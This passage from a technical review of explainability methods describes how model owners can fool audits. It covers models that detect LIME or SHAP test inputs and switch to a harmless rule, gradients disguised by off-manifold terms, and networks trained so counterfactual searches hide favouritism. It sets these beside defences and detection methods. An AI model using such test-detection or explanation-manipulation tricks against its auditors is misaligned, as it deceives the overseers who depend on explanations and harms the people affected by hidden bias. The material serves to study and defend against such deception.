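Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the infeasible attacks resembled the feasible ones. They measured this by the cosine similarity between the two kinds of change, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular directions. The average was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware, where the feasible changes were also much larger. In the botnet data, both attacks mainly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. By this account, an unrealistic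 training example is useful if it is altered in the direction a real attacker would take.

Similar directions can't be the whole explanation, because they were about as similar for text as for botnets, but protection was much weaker for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the synonym attack reached a wider range of places near the boundary than the spelling attack did. The botnet and malware tests also differed in model and training method, which may account for some of the failure on malware. The botnet detector was a neural network that received new attacks throughout training. The malware detector was a random forest retrained once on a fixed set of examples, and the PGD examples in that set had been aimed at a separate neural network.

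Training on feasible attacks can fail too. Botnets often contact their operators through automatically generated website names, and detectors try to recognise these names. The *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes CharBot, a simple attack that generates names the detectors miss. Retraining two leading detectors on CharBot's names did not raise their detection rates to a practical level. The survey concludes that a detector needs more information than the name.

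## Whether off-manifold tests can be deceived

A model's owner can alter the model to fool a test. Suppose a lender wants to decide loans by sex, and a regulator can see the model's output for any input but can't inspect its code. If the regulator uses LIME or SHAP, most of the test inputs will be noisy or spliced records unlike any real applicant's. A lender that can recognise such records can apply a harmless rule to them and go on discriminating against real applicants. Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

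### Models that switch rules during a test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such models from three parts: a biased rule $b$ that uses only a sensitive feature, a harmless rule $h$ that uses only unrelated ones, and a discriminator that guesses whether a record is real. The combined model is

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if the discriminator takes } x \text{ for a real record,} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

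To train the discriminator, they altered real records roughly as the explanation method would. For LIME, they added random noise to every feature. For SHAP, they replaced a random subset of features with values from cluster centres, which are averages of similar records. They then trained a random forest to tell the altered records from the originals.

They used three datasets. COMPAS describes 6,172 defendants in Florida and their estimated risk of reoffending, and the biased rule used race. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and the biased rule used the white share of the population. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and the biased rule used gender. The harmless rule used decoy features, which were one or two columns of random numbers or, for German Credit, the size of the loan payments relative to income.

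The middle columns of the table show the percentage of test records for which the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP still matched the biased rule on real records.

| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100 | 84 | 67 | 91 |
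| Communities and Crime | 100 | 100 | 71 | 75 |
| German Credit | 91 | 85 | – | 80 |

LIME is easier to fool than SHAP because its inputs are easier to recognise. For example, LIME's noise turns a yes-or-no entry into a fraction, which no real record contains. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the attacks in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, and the discriminators were 99% accurate on LIME's inputs and 71% to 85% accurate on SHAP's.

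The attack on SHAP also removed some of the bias the owner intended. In Communities and Crime, the model agreed with the biased rule 75% of the time. Because the harmless rule was a random decoy that would agree with the biased rule about half the time by chance, this suggests that about half of the real communities got the harmless rule's answer. In the attack on LIME, the model matched the biased rule on every real test record.

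Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME, so an auditor can gain something by using both. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS results almost exactly, then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product identified race reliably against weaker discriminators and failed more gradually as the discriminators improved. But the researchers never trained a discriminator to recognise the inputs of both methods, as a model owner who expected this test would.

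### Hiding a feature behind an equation

A model doesn't need a separate discriminator to give a misleading explanation. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show this first for a linear model with weights $a$. Suppose that every real record satisfies the equation $w \cdot x = 0$. The owner can replace the model's score with

$$\tilde f(x) = a \cdot x + c + \lambda\,(w \cdot x).$$

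The added term is zero for every real record, so the predictions on the data stay the same for any $\lambda$, but the gradient changes from $a$ to $a + \lambda w$. The earlier model $g$ is the case where $w = (1, -1)$ and $\lambda = K$.

In their example, a bank scores applicants by gender and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. It then adds a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income, so every record satisfies $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0$. Adding $\lambda(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score, with $\lambda = 1{,}000$, changes the gradient from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$. The decisions stay the same, but the explanation now suggests that they depend on the applicant's finances.

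The gradient for gender only looks small. It is still 0.9, because the equation doesn't involve gender. To bring it to zero, the owner would need an equation that relates gender to other columns, which is how the census network that Frye and colleagues retrained could ignore the column for sex. An auditor who knows about the tax rule can also undo the trick by multiplying each gradient by its feature's value and adding the products for related features. Income contributes 400.1 times income and taxes contribute −400 times income, which leaves the original 0.1 times income.

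The trick also requires the equation to hold very precisely. If rounding makes $w \cdot x$ equal 0.001 instead of 0 for some applicant, the score changes by 1, which is more than the weight on gender. Real data usually lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it, so an owner who strengthens the disguise also changes the model's predictions more.

Anders and colleagues extended the argument to curved manifolds and nonlinear models. Close to the manifold, one can describe each point by $d$ coordinates along it and $D - d$ coordinates that measure the displacement away from it. Adding a multiple of each displacement to the model changes nothing on the manifold, where all displacements are zero, but it sets the slope in every off-manifold direction to any chosen value. They proved that these local changes can be joined into one smooth function. For any model and any target explanation, there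 is therefore another model that agrees with the first on all the data and whose gradient matches the target everywhere except in the $d$ tangent directions. If the entries of both explanations are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the average squared error per entry is at most

$$\frac{d}{D}.$$

For CIFAR-10, with an intrinsic dimension of 20, this is 0.0065, so the owner controls nearly the whole explanation. For the bank's three columns it is 2/3, so the theorem guarantees very little. The theorem is therefore a much stronger warning about images than about small tables.

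It also shows only that a manipulated model exists, not that one can be found. To find one, Anders and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to match an original network's outputs while making every explanation look like a picture of the number 42. The explanations had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The effect held on test images. A single network produced the false picture under three explanation methods: the plain gradient, Input × Gradient, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image.

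### Projecting explanations onto the data

If the owner can choose only the off-manifold part of a gradient, an auditor can discard that part. Anders and colleagues proposed doing this by projecting each explanation onto the tangent space. In the bank's example, the honest gradient $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and the manipulated one $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$ both project to about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$. Gender is again clearly the main factor, and the small weight on income is now shared with taxes. In general, any two models that agree on the whole manifold have the same projected gradient.

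For real images, the auditor has to estimate the tangent space. Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours for the digits and Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so they used the decoder of an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. After projection, the number 42 largely disappeared, and the explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked similar. On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained to manipulate the projected explanations were much less successful than those trained to manipulate ordinary explanations.

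This works well for a regulator who only wants to know how a model treats real applicants. It gives no protection where the estimated tangent directions are wrong, and no one can independently check them on photographs. Like conditional Shapley values, it also hides how badly the bank's manipulated model would behave if the tax column stopped matching income.

### Making test inputs harder to recognise

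Sarpong and Commey recommend that methods that query a model restrict their queries to the data manifold. A discriminator can't separate test inputs from real records if the two have the same distribution. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tried to get close to this by generating inputs with a variational autoencoder, a network of bell-shaped units, or a forest of random trees. They also let the attackers train with the same generators, which makes the test much fairer than one against an attacker who expects the old inputs.

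With the forest or the network of bell-shaped units, the attack was much less effective against LIME on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many columns in that dataset are shares of a population that must add up to 1. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that the discriminators learned such rules but the generators did not. With the autoencoder, the attack was more effective against LIME than before. The defence therefore depends on the generator reproducing the data at least as precisely as a discriminator can check them.

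SHAP improved most with the forest generator, but less than LIME did. It still combined generated values with values from the record under study, so some of the resulting records were unrealistic. An older Shapley method, IME, was already fairly robust without a generator. IME fills in values from real records, while SHAP uses cluster centres, which are averages of records. This difference may account for part of SHAP's weakness.

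EMaP's samples were also harder for discriminators to detect, and ManifoldShap ignores model outputs outside its region. Both methods still depend on how well the user has estimated the data manifold.

Carmichael and Scheirer leave the test inputs unchanged and look for signs of cheating in the model's answers. Their method compares the model's answer for each input with its answers for the nearest real records. If the model switches rules during a test, these answers should differ more often for test inputs than for real ones. The method flags the model if the difference between the two rates exceeds a threshold.

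| | Honest models | Cheating models |
|---|---|---|
| Difference on LIME's inputs | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Difference on SHAP's inputs | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

The gap in which to place the threshold was wide for SHAP but only 0.01 for LIME, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Carmichael and Scheirer could place the LIME threshold in that gap because they knew which models were cheating, which an auditor wouldn't know. When they removed the suspicious inputs and recomputed the explanations, the sensitive feature returned to a high rank in most cases. They did not test owners who cheat only occasionally, and they assume the auditor has collected real records independently.

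That last assumption matters because an owner who supplies the data can deceive a test without changing the model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) describes how to lower a sensitive feature's score by choosing which background records SHAP splices in. The attack applies only to marginal Shapley values. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still counts such manipulation among the field's most significant findings. It also cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, detecting deceptive explanations is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

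### Whether conditional values are safe

Frye and colleagues consider conditional Shapley values safe from this kind of manipulation because the values are the same for any two models that agree on the data. Yeh and colleagues reply that even exactly computed conditional values can be manipulated, citing their proof that these values fail the robustness condition.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different changes to the model. Frye and colleagues assume that the models agree on every possible real record, while Yeh and colleagues allow them to differ where real records are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a certain combination of features $S$, and the owner changes the output by 1 for nearly all such people. The average output over the population changes by at most 0.0001, but $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ for a person with that combination changes by almost 1. A check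 of overall accuracy would probably miss the change. But the explanation changes only because the model treats some real people differently, as in the similar proof by Taufiq and colleagues.

The census experiment, in which conditional scores for sex fell by more than half, is weaker evidence than the proof. For one of the two conditional estimates, Yeh and colleagues kept the estimated density of every record above a minimum, so impossible records still had some influence. For the other, they retrained the surrogate network that computes the explanation. Its validation error was 0.0278 before retraining and 0.0277 afterwards, so a user checking the surrogate's accuracy would not have noticed the change. That is a good reason not to let a model's owner supply the surrogate, but it doesn't show that exact conditional values would have changed as much.

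### Plausible counterfactuals from a dishonest model

Tests that return realistic inputs can also be deceived. Auditors sometimes compare how much members of two groups would have to change to get a favourable decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks that looked fair in this comparison but secretly let one group get a favourable decision with much smaller changes.

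They trained each network together with a small input perturbation $\delta$. The training penalised any difference between the groups in the average size of the changes the search recommended when it started from their real records. It also rewarded small recommended changes for the favoured group when the search started from $x + \delta$. In one example, adding half a year to a man's age before the search greatly reduced the changes he would need to make to get a loan.

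This is possible because most counterfactual searches improve the input in small steps and stop when no small step helps. A search can miss a nearby solution when it starts from $x$ but find it when it starts from $x + \delta$. For Communities and Crime, where the favourable decision is a prediction of low crime, the average costs were as follows.

| Search method | Mostly Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, after adding $\delta$ |
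|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Sparse version | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

On German Credit, $\delta$ roughly halved the cost for every method. The manipulated networks were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

The prototype method includes a term that keeps counterfactuals close to the data, but this didn't prevent the deception. Slack and colleagues also used an outlier score to check whether the manipulated networks gave less plausible counterfactuals. Their text describes these counterfactuals as more typical of the data than an ordinary network's, while a caption describes them as slightly less realistic. The difference was small either way, so an auditor who checked only plausibility would have found little wrong, even if the counterfactuals were much further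 from the original records than necessary.

A better check is whether the search has missed a closer solution. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point, the advantage from $\delta$ fell to a factor of 1.2, compared with 16.9 when the search started from the average favourable record. The networks trained against the noisy search were also less accurate, at 75% instead of 81%. Searching over fewer features and using smaller networks also made the deception harder, although the smaller networks reduced accuracy from 80% to 72%. Slack and colleagues call for search methods that are guaranteed to find the best solution, which would remove the weakness this attack relies on.

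### Models that nobody has rigged

These attacks show how wrong an explanation can be when someone has designed the model to mislead, but not how wrong explanations usually are. An honest developer has no reason to add a term like $1{,}000\,(w \cdot x)$, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. When gradient descent trains a linear model, each step adds multiples of training records to the weights. If every record satisfies $w \cdot x = 0$, these steps never change the part of the weights along $w$, which keeps its random, usually small, starting value.

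Small arbitrary parts of the gradient can still add up when there are thousands of off-manifold directions, as in images. Anders and colleagues found that projection also made the explanations of their unmanipulated networks less noisy. They attribute the noise to the off-manifold parts of the gradient, which training leaves essentially random. This fits Bordt and colleagues' finding that ordinary gradients lie mostly off the manifold.

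For tables, the evidence is more reassuring about SHAP than about LIME. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja explained four kinds of honest model on their three datasets, using the original inputs and then generated ones. On average, the SHAP and IME scores hardly changed, while the LIME scores changed considerably. However, their version of SHAP still splices records, so fully realistic inputs might give different scores. Even without deception, splicing often gave wrong explanations of Frye and colleagues' outlier detector.

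Carmichael and Scheirer's method can also flag a model that was not built to deceive. It detects unusual outputs, whatever their cause, and a model that extrapolates badly may produce them on LIME's inputs. The non-deceptive models in their experiments were simple rules based on a single feature, so the false-alarm rate for flexible models such as neural networks is unknown.

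## Whether realistic counterfactuals describe the model or the generator

Several defences against dishonest models need realistic test inputs, which usually come from a second, generative model. Counterfactual explanations of images depend even more on generative models, because the generated picture is the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a face "not blond", and the explanation is a convincing photograph of the same person with blond hair and heavier make-up. The make-up may be there because the classifier responds to it, or because blond hair and heavier make-up usually occurred together in the generator's training photographs.

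Wachter and colleagues proposed searching for an input that reaches the target output and stays close to the original. On images, this is also a way to produce adversarial examples. Suppose a model's output rises by $m$ for each unit of change in any of $n$ pixel values, and has to rise by $A$. Changing one value by $A/m$ gives a squared distance of $A^2/m^2$, while changing every value by $A/(mn)$ gives the same rise at a squared distance of $A^2/(m^2 n)$. For a full-size photograph with 150,528 values, the distance is 388 times smaller for the faint change to every value than for the change to one. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, accordingly describe minimising the error in the output plus the squared distance as a good strategy for finding adversarial perturbations.

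Wachter and colleagues recommended a different distance, which divides each feature's absolute change by that feature's typical spread and adds up the results. If all pixels have the same spread, a large change to one pixel gives no greater distance than small changes to every pixel with the same total. If some pixels influence the model's output more than others, changing only the most influential one gives the shortest distance. In a table, this produces short explanations that mention one or two columns. In a photograph, a few altered pixels are usually no more meaningful than many faintly altered ones. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem and wrote that it matters at least as much for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close, and that using counterfactuals reliably on images would first require a better description of what natural images look like.

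### Searching through a generator's latent space

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples by adjusting an image's latent code instead of its pixels. Nearly the same search can produce counterfactual explanations. This search starts from a code $z$ whose generated image $g(z)$ matches the original, and changes $z$ until the classifier $f$ gives $g(z)$ the target label.

Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, the table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent number. By the chain rule, the classifier's output rises fastest when the code moves along $J^\top \nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. If the code takes a small step $\lambda J^\top \nabla f$, the image moves by $J$ times that step:

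$$x \;\to\; x + \lambda\, J J^\top \nabla f .$$

A search over pixels would move the image along $\nabla f$, so the two searches differ only by the matrix $JJ^\top$. The singular values of $J$ measure how much the generator stretches or shrinks latent steps in each of a set of perpendicular image directions, and $JJ^\top$ multiplies the gradient's component in each direction by the square of that value. Suppose the singular value is 1 in a direction along the manifold and 0.01 in a direction across it. A gradient of $(1, 10)$ then becomes $(1, 0.001)$. The pixel search would move the image at 84 degrees to the manifold, and the latent search would move it at less than a tenth of a degree.

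In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) gave this derivation and proved that a good generator has such small singular values. Their main theorem concerns normalising flows, which are invertible networks with as many latent numbers as pixels. If the data form a thin layer around a manifold and the flow has learned their distribution well, it has to compress the spread of its latent codes to fit the thickness of that layer. As the layer gets thinner, the squared singular values across it shrink to zero. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. GANs and autoencoders usually have far fewer latent numbers than pixels, and for them the proof also assumes that the generator can produce all the real data.

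The generator shrinks the off-manifold part of the gradient by a fixed factor, so a steep enough model can still pull the search away from the data. Take the model $g = x_1 + K(x_1 - x_2)$ from earlier sections and a generator with singular values of 1 and 0.01. At $K = 10$, the gradient $(11, -10)$ becomes about $(0.501, 0.499)$, and the search changes the two columns together, as in real records. At $K = 1{,}000$, the gradient becomes $(0.60, 0.40)$, and the search changes the first column 1.5 times as much as the second.

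### Tests of diffeomorphic counterfactuals

A flow is a diffeomorphism, meaning a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Dombrowski and colleagues first trained a flow on points along a helix in three-dimensional space, and trained a classifier to tell the helix's upper half from its lower half. In 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for the ordinary search and 0.01 for the latent search.

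They then turned handwritten 4s into 9s, non-blond hair into blond hair in celebrity photographs, and healthy chest X-rays into X-rays of an enlarged heart, each time until the classifier was 99% confident. They also raised and lowered the output of a network that counts people in video frames from a shopping mall. The latent search closed the gap at the top of the 4, recoloured the hair, brightened the area around the heart, and added pedestrians at the edges of the frame, while the pixel search produced faint noise.

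For the celebrity photographs, the adversarial examples from the pixel search were an average distance of 2.8 from the originals in pixel space, compared with 19.1 for the images from the latent search. In the flow's latent space, the adversarial examples were further from the originals, at 474 compared with 138.

Dombrowski and colleagues also ran the altered images through simpler, separately trained classifiers. These classifiers assigned the target label to the counterfactuals much more often than to the adversarial examples. This is good evidence that the counterfactual changes were relevant to the task, although the X-ray classifier used for the check was only 70% accurate. It is weaker evidence that the changes explain the original classifier, because a change that affects only that classifier may be what someone needs to see to understand its errors.

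### Better paths through the latent space

The matrix $JJ^\top$ suppresses the off-manifold part of the gradient, but it also changes the direction of the search along the manifold. Suppose a generator stretches changes in hair colour by 3 and changes in a smile by 1, and a classifier is twice as sensitive to the smile as to hair colour, with a gradient of $(1, 2)$. Each step of the latent search then moves the image in proportion to $(9, 2)$, which is mainly a change in hair colour. A user would wrongly conclude that the classifier depends mainly on hair colour. A second generator that produced the same images from differently scaled codes would give a different explanation of the same classifier.

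Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, correct for this stretching. A Riemannian metric is a rule for measuring length that can vary from place to place. They measure a latent step by how far it moves the decoded record, and add a cost for entering regions where the decoder of a variational autoencoder is uncertain. With $J_\sigma$ as the Jacobian of that uncertainty, the code moves along

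$$M^{-1} J^\top \nabla f, \qquad M = J^\top J + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma .$$

Where the uncertainty is constant, the second term of $M$ vanishes and the record moves along $J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top \nabla f$. This is the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold, so $(1, 2)$ stays $(1, 2)$. The correction works only if the latent space has fewer dimensions than the data. For a flow, $J$ is square and invertible, so the expression reduces to $\nabla f$ and the search again produces adversarial examples.

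The uncertainty term keeps the search away from gaps in the data. Dombrowski and colleagues' proof covers small steps with a well-trained generator, but a long search can reach codes that are rare in training, where nothing guarantees a realistic output. Pegios and colleagues showed this on a curved surface with a hole in it, where paths through a flow's latent space crossed the hole and the Riemannian paths went around it.

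They used an autoencoder with five latent variables to look for changes to census records that would raise a person's predicted income above $50,000. The table shows the average distance from each successful counterfactual to the nearest training record, and how often the prediction changed.

| Steps | Search | Distance to nearest record | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ordinary latent | 0.20 | 99% |
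| 50 | Riemannian | 0.04 | 70% |
| 150 | Ordinary latent | 0.41 | 99% |
| 150 | Riemannian | 0.05 | 97% |

The Riemannian search was slower, but after 150 steps it succeeded almost as often as the ordinary search did after 50, and its results were four times closer to real records. The benefit nearly disappeared on a set of credit records. After 150 steps, the distance to real records was 0.024 for the Riemannian search and 0.026 for the ordinary search, and the Riemannian search changed 93% of predictions while the ordinary search changed all of them.

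Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, keep the simple search and make it easier to use. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, uses essentially the same update as Dombrowski and colleagues, without a distance penalty, and works with any existing generator that has a compact latent space. To describe each counterfactual in words, they train a predictor for every labelled attribute, such as lipstick or facial hair, and report how much each prediction changed. The description can only mention attributes that have labels. When one counterfactual for a gender classifier shortened a person's hair, the scores did not capture this because the dataset had no label for hair length. Goldwasser and Hooker aimed for simplicity rather than the best images, and did not compare the method with a wide range of others.

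Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that all these searches can still end in on-manifold adversarial examples when the generator is powerful. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, measures distance by the change in the internal activations of a separate network trained to resist attacks. A geodesic is a shortest path. The method draws a path of latent codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ from the original image to a real image of the target class, and shortens it by minimising

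$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k} \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\bigl\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\bigr\|^2,$$

where $h_k$ is the $k$-th chosen layer of the robust network, $w_k$ adjusts for the layer's size and $\delta t = 1/T$. It then frees the far end of the path and pulls it towards the original, while a second term keeps the classifier's prediction at the target class. From time to time, it replaces the endpoint with the nearest point on the path that already has the target label.

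Zaher and colleagues used this to explain ordinary classifiers of animals, faces and plant leaves. On the animals, it changed 95% of predictions, while four earlier latent searches changed 92% to 98%. Its counterfactuals were 0.31 from the originals, compared with 1.75 to 2.90 for the earlier methods, when distance was measured with another robust network that was not used in the search. REVISE, an earlier method that directly penalises pixel distance, produced the closest counterfactuals by that measure.

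The robust metric alone probably can't account for the improvement. Adversarial changes hardly move a robust network's activations, so such changes are short under the metric. A search that only minimised this distance could therefore still return an adversarial example. Starting from a real image of the target class avoids many adversarial examples, and Zaher and colleagues call this starting point critical.

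### What the generator contributes

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object that a second model takes over the task of learning what realistic data look like. The resulting explanation may seem plausible to people without accurately describing the classifier.

In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, the classifier gave a handwritten 6 only a 15% probability of being a 6. Encoding and rebuilding the image with the autoencoder raised the probability to 27%, and the search for a counterfactual then raised it to 70%. Over a fifth of the total increase therefore came from the generator's reconstruction, which took no account of the classifier. Comparing the counterfactual with the rebuilt image instead of the original removes the effect of reconstruction, but the directions of the search still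 depend on the generator.

A search confined to real records can hide which column the two-column model uses. The model uses only $x_1$ when $K = 0$ and only $x_2$ when $K = -1$. In both cases the search starts at $(1, 1)$ and moves towards $(0, 0)$, so it returns the same counterfactual. It also can't reveal that the model with $K = 10$ changes its decision after a step of 0.07 off the data. Conditional Shapley values miss these differences too, because they also evaluate the model only on realistic records.

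With images, the generator's training data limit which counterfactuals it can produce. Suppose a classifier recognises smiles partly by a copyright mark in the corner of the photograph. A generator trained only on unmarked photographs can't draw the mark, so its counterfactuals will change the mouth. They would look better than a counterfactual that added the mark, and would leave an engineer believing that the classifier works properly.

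When a generated counterfactual succeeds, the classifier gives the new image the target label, and for someone interested only in realistic inputs that may be enough. But it is a mistake to assume that every visible difference from the original image is a cause of the new label. One can test this by restoring parts of the original image and checking whether the label changes back, which requires no further assumption about what is realistic.

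The objection applies especially to Zaher and colleagues' method, which takes its images from the generator and its distances from the robust network. One score they list under "faithfulness" measures whether a counterfactual lands among real images of the target class in a robust network's feature space, which is evidence of realism rather than faithfulness. If an ordinary classifier relies on faint patterns that robust networks ignore, a faithful explanation would show those patterns, but this method is designed to avoid them.

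### Only as much realism as the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues try to make counterfactuals realistic using only properties of the classifier itself, drawing on energy-based modelling and conformal prediction. They call the resulting counterfactuals "only as plausible as the model permits".

Energy-based modelling treats a classifier's raw score $s_y(x)$ for a class $y$ as a statement of how typical the input $x$ is of that class:

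$$p(x \mid y) \propto \exp\bigl(s_y(x)\bigr).$$

A search can then favour inputs that the classifier scores as typical. If the classifier has learned what a handwritten 9 looks like, these inputs resemble real 9s. A linear classifier's score rises without limit in one direction, so the inputs it scores as most typical are extreme and unlike any real record. A counterfactual guided mainly by those scores would look unrealistic, but it would accurately show that the classifier has learned a boundary between classes and not how the data are distributed. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to turn a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. A set with only one label indicates that the classifier is fairly certain, so a search can also favour inputs with small sets.

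Elliott and colleagues had already improved image counterfactuals without a generator by adding a penalty on changes in the classifier's intermediate layers, so that a search can't succeed by amplifying a tiny input change from layer to layer. The altered images still look the same as the originals, but the changes are concentrated on the object, and a map of them serves as the explanation. The gain was small. In 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a box around the largest changed region failed to locate the object 43% of the time, compared with 46% without the extra penalty and 44% for the best existing methods.

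Altmeyer and colleagues conclude from their experiments that their method reconciles faithfulness and plausibility. Both aims can be met only if the model has learned realistic features. Otherwise, an image that accurately shows what the model has learned about a class will look unrealistic. Counterfactuals for adversarially trained networks should therefore depend less on a generator, since more of these networks' gradient lies along the data manifold.

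Some evidence suggests that realism can improve faithfulness. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second version of each classifier from different starting weights and checked whether counterfactuals made for the first also changed the second's label. On artificial images of squares, 96% of their method's counterfactuals did, compared with 41% when they removed the generative model that kept the search on the manifold. But this test counts a change as unfaithful if it works on one set of weights and not the other. It therefore measures how well an explanation shows what networks of this kind learn from the data, and excludes faults peculiar to the network someone plans to use.

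Realism was also far from sufficient. Bender and colleagues gave three earlier methods the same type of diffusion model. On photographs with a planted copyright mark, 12% to 56% of those methods' counterfactuals passed the test, while every counterfactual from Bender and colleagues' own method passed.

### An engineer looking for faults

Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality image that clearly reveals the features a classifier uses is more useful to an engineer than a beautiful one that doesn't. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer small irregularities for the search to exploit. SCE restores original pixels where it can and forces each new counterfactual for an image to differ from the previous ones. The search stops only when the original classifier's label changes.

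The researchers tested whether the explanations help repair a model. In each training set, they planted a misleading clue correlated with the right answer. A simulated user who knew the true answers inspected the counterfactuals and proposed corrections to the data, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. The table shows the percentage of the classifier's previous errors that disappeared after retraining, measured on test images without the misleading correlation. A negative number means errors increased.

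| Misleading clue | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright mark on photographs, for smiling | 38 | 3 | 8 | 70 |
| Background brightness, for a square's brightness | 0 | 9 | −3 | 93 |
| Hospital of origin, for cancer in tissue samples | 7 | −4 | 16 | 22 |

The simulated user never misread a picture, so a real engineer would probably achieve less. Still, the test measures something engineers need that image quality doesn't provide. Even on photographs without a planted clue, SCE found that changing features associated with the person's sex could change the classifier's answer from "blond" to "not blond". This result is useless as advice about hair, but it shows engineers that the classifier has learned to use the wrong features.

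### An applicant looking for advice

A rejected loan applicant has more reason to want realism, because unrealistic advice may be harmful. *Simple Steps to Success* (Hamer, Perello and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, credit score and bank balance. For one applicant, the shortest way across the decision boundary is to lower the credit score and slightly raise the balance. This moves the applicant away from everyone the model approves, into a region where its approval is an extrapolation.

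Their method, StEP, needs no generator. It sorts the training records into clusters and, for an applicant $x$, computes one direction of change for each cluster $\mathcal{X}_c$:

$$d_c = \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}_c,\; f(x') = 1} \alpha\bigl(\|x' - x\|\bigr)\,(x' - x).$$

The sum runs over the approved people in the cluster, and the weight $\alpha$ gives nearby people more influence. Each direction therefore leads towards a group of real approved applicants. Without the clusters, the sum could point between two groups, where there may be nobody. The applicant picks a direction, makes part of the change and can then ask for new directions. Because the weights depend on distance, converting a column from pounds to pence can change the advice, so a lender would have to put the columns on a common scale first.

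Hamer and colleagues proved that only this formula satisfies six conditions they consider desirable. One condition requires the same advice for any two models that agree on the training data. An engineer would find this unacceptable because it hides everything a model does outside that data, but for an applicant who will remain among ordinary applicants, it prevents bad advice based on the model's behavior there.

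A realistic counterfactual can still describe a different person from the applicant. Pegios and colleagues marked only age as unchangeable in their credit data, yet both the ordinary and the Riemannian searches changed it in at least 96% of cases. That figure doesn't measure the size of the changes, but staying on the manifold doesn't prevent a search from changing age, because people of every age exist. Useful advice requires separate rules about what the applicant can change, and some knowledge of what else will change as a result. For example, Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating a change in income together with a change in career.

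Wachter and colleagues also intended counterfactuals to help people understand and contest decisions, not only to give them advice. In their law-school data, the counterfactuals for Black students changed the students' race, which showed that the model's predictions for those students depended on race. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the ways to change a decision. A lender that holds race fixed in every search will give applicants more practical advice, but will also withhold evidence they could use to challenge the decision.

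## Whether changes to a network's internal activations are realistic

Researchers also test networks by changing activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Even when the input is an ordinary sentence or photograph, the changed activations may form a vector unlike any that a real input produces. The later layers still compute an output from it.

Most of this work concerns language models. Such a model keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds its own result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and commonly change it in three ways:

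- **Activation patching** copies an activation, or part of one, from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If copying in an activation from a run about Italy changes the answer to "Rome", that activation probably carries the country.
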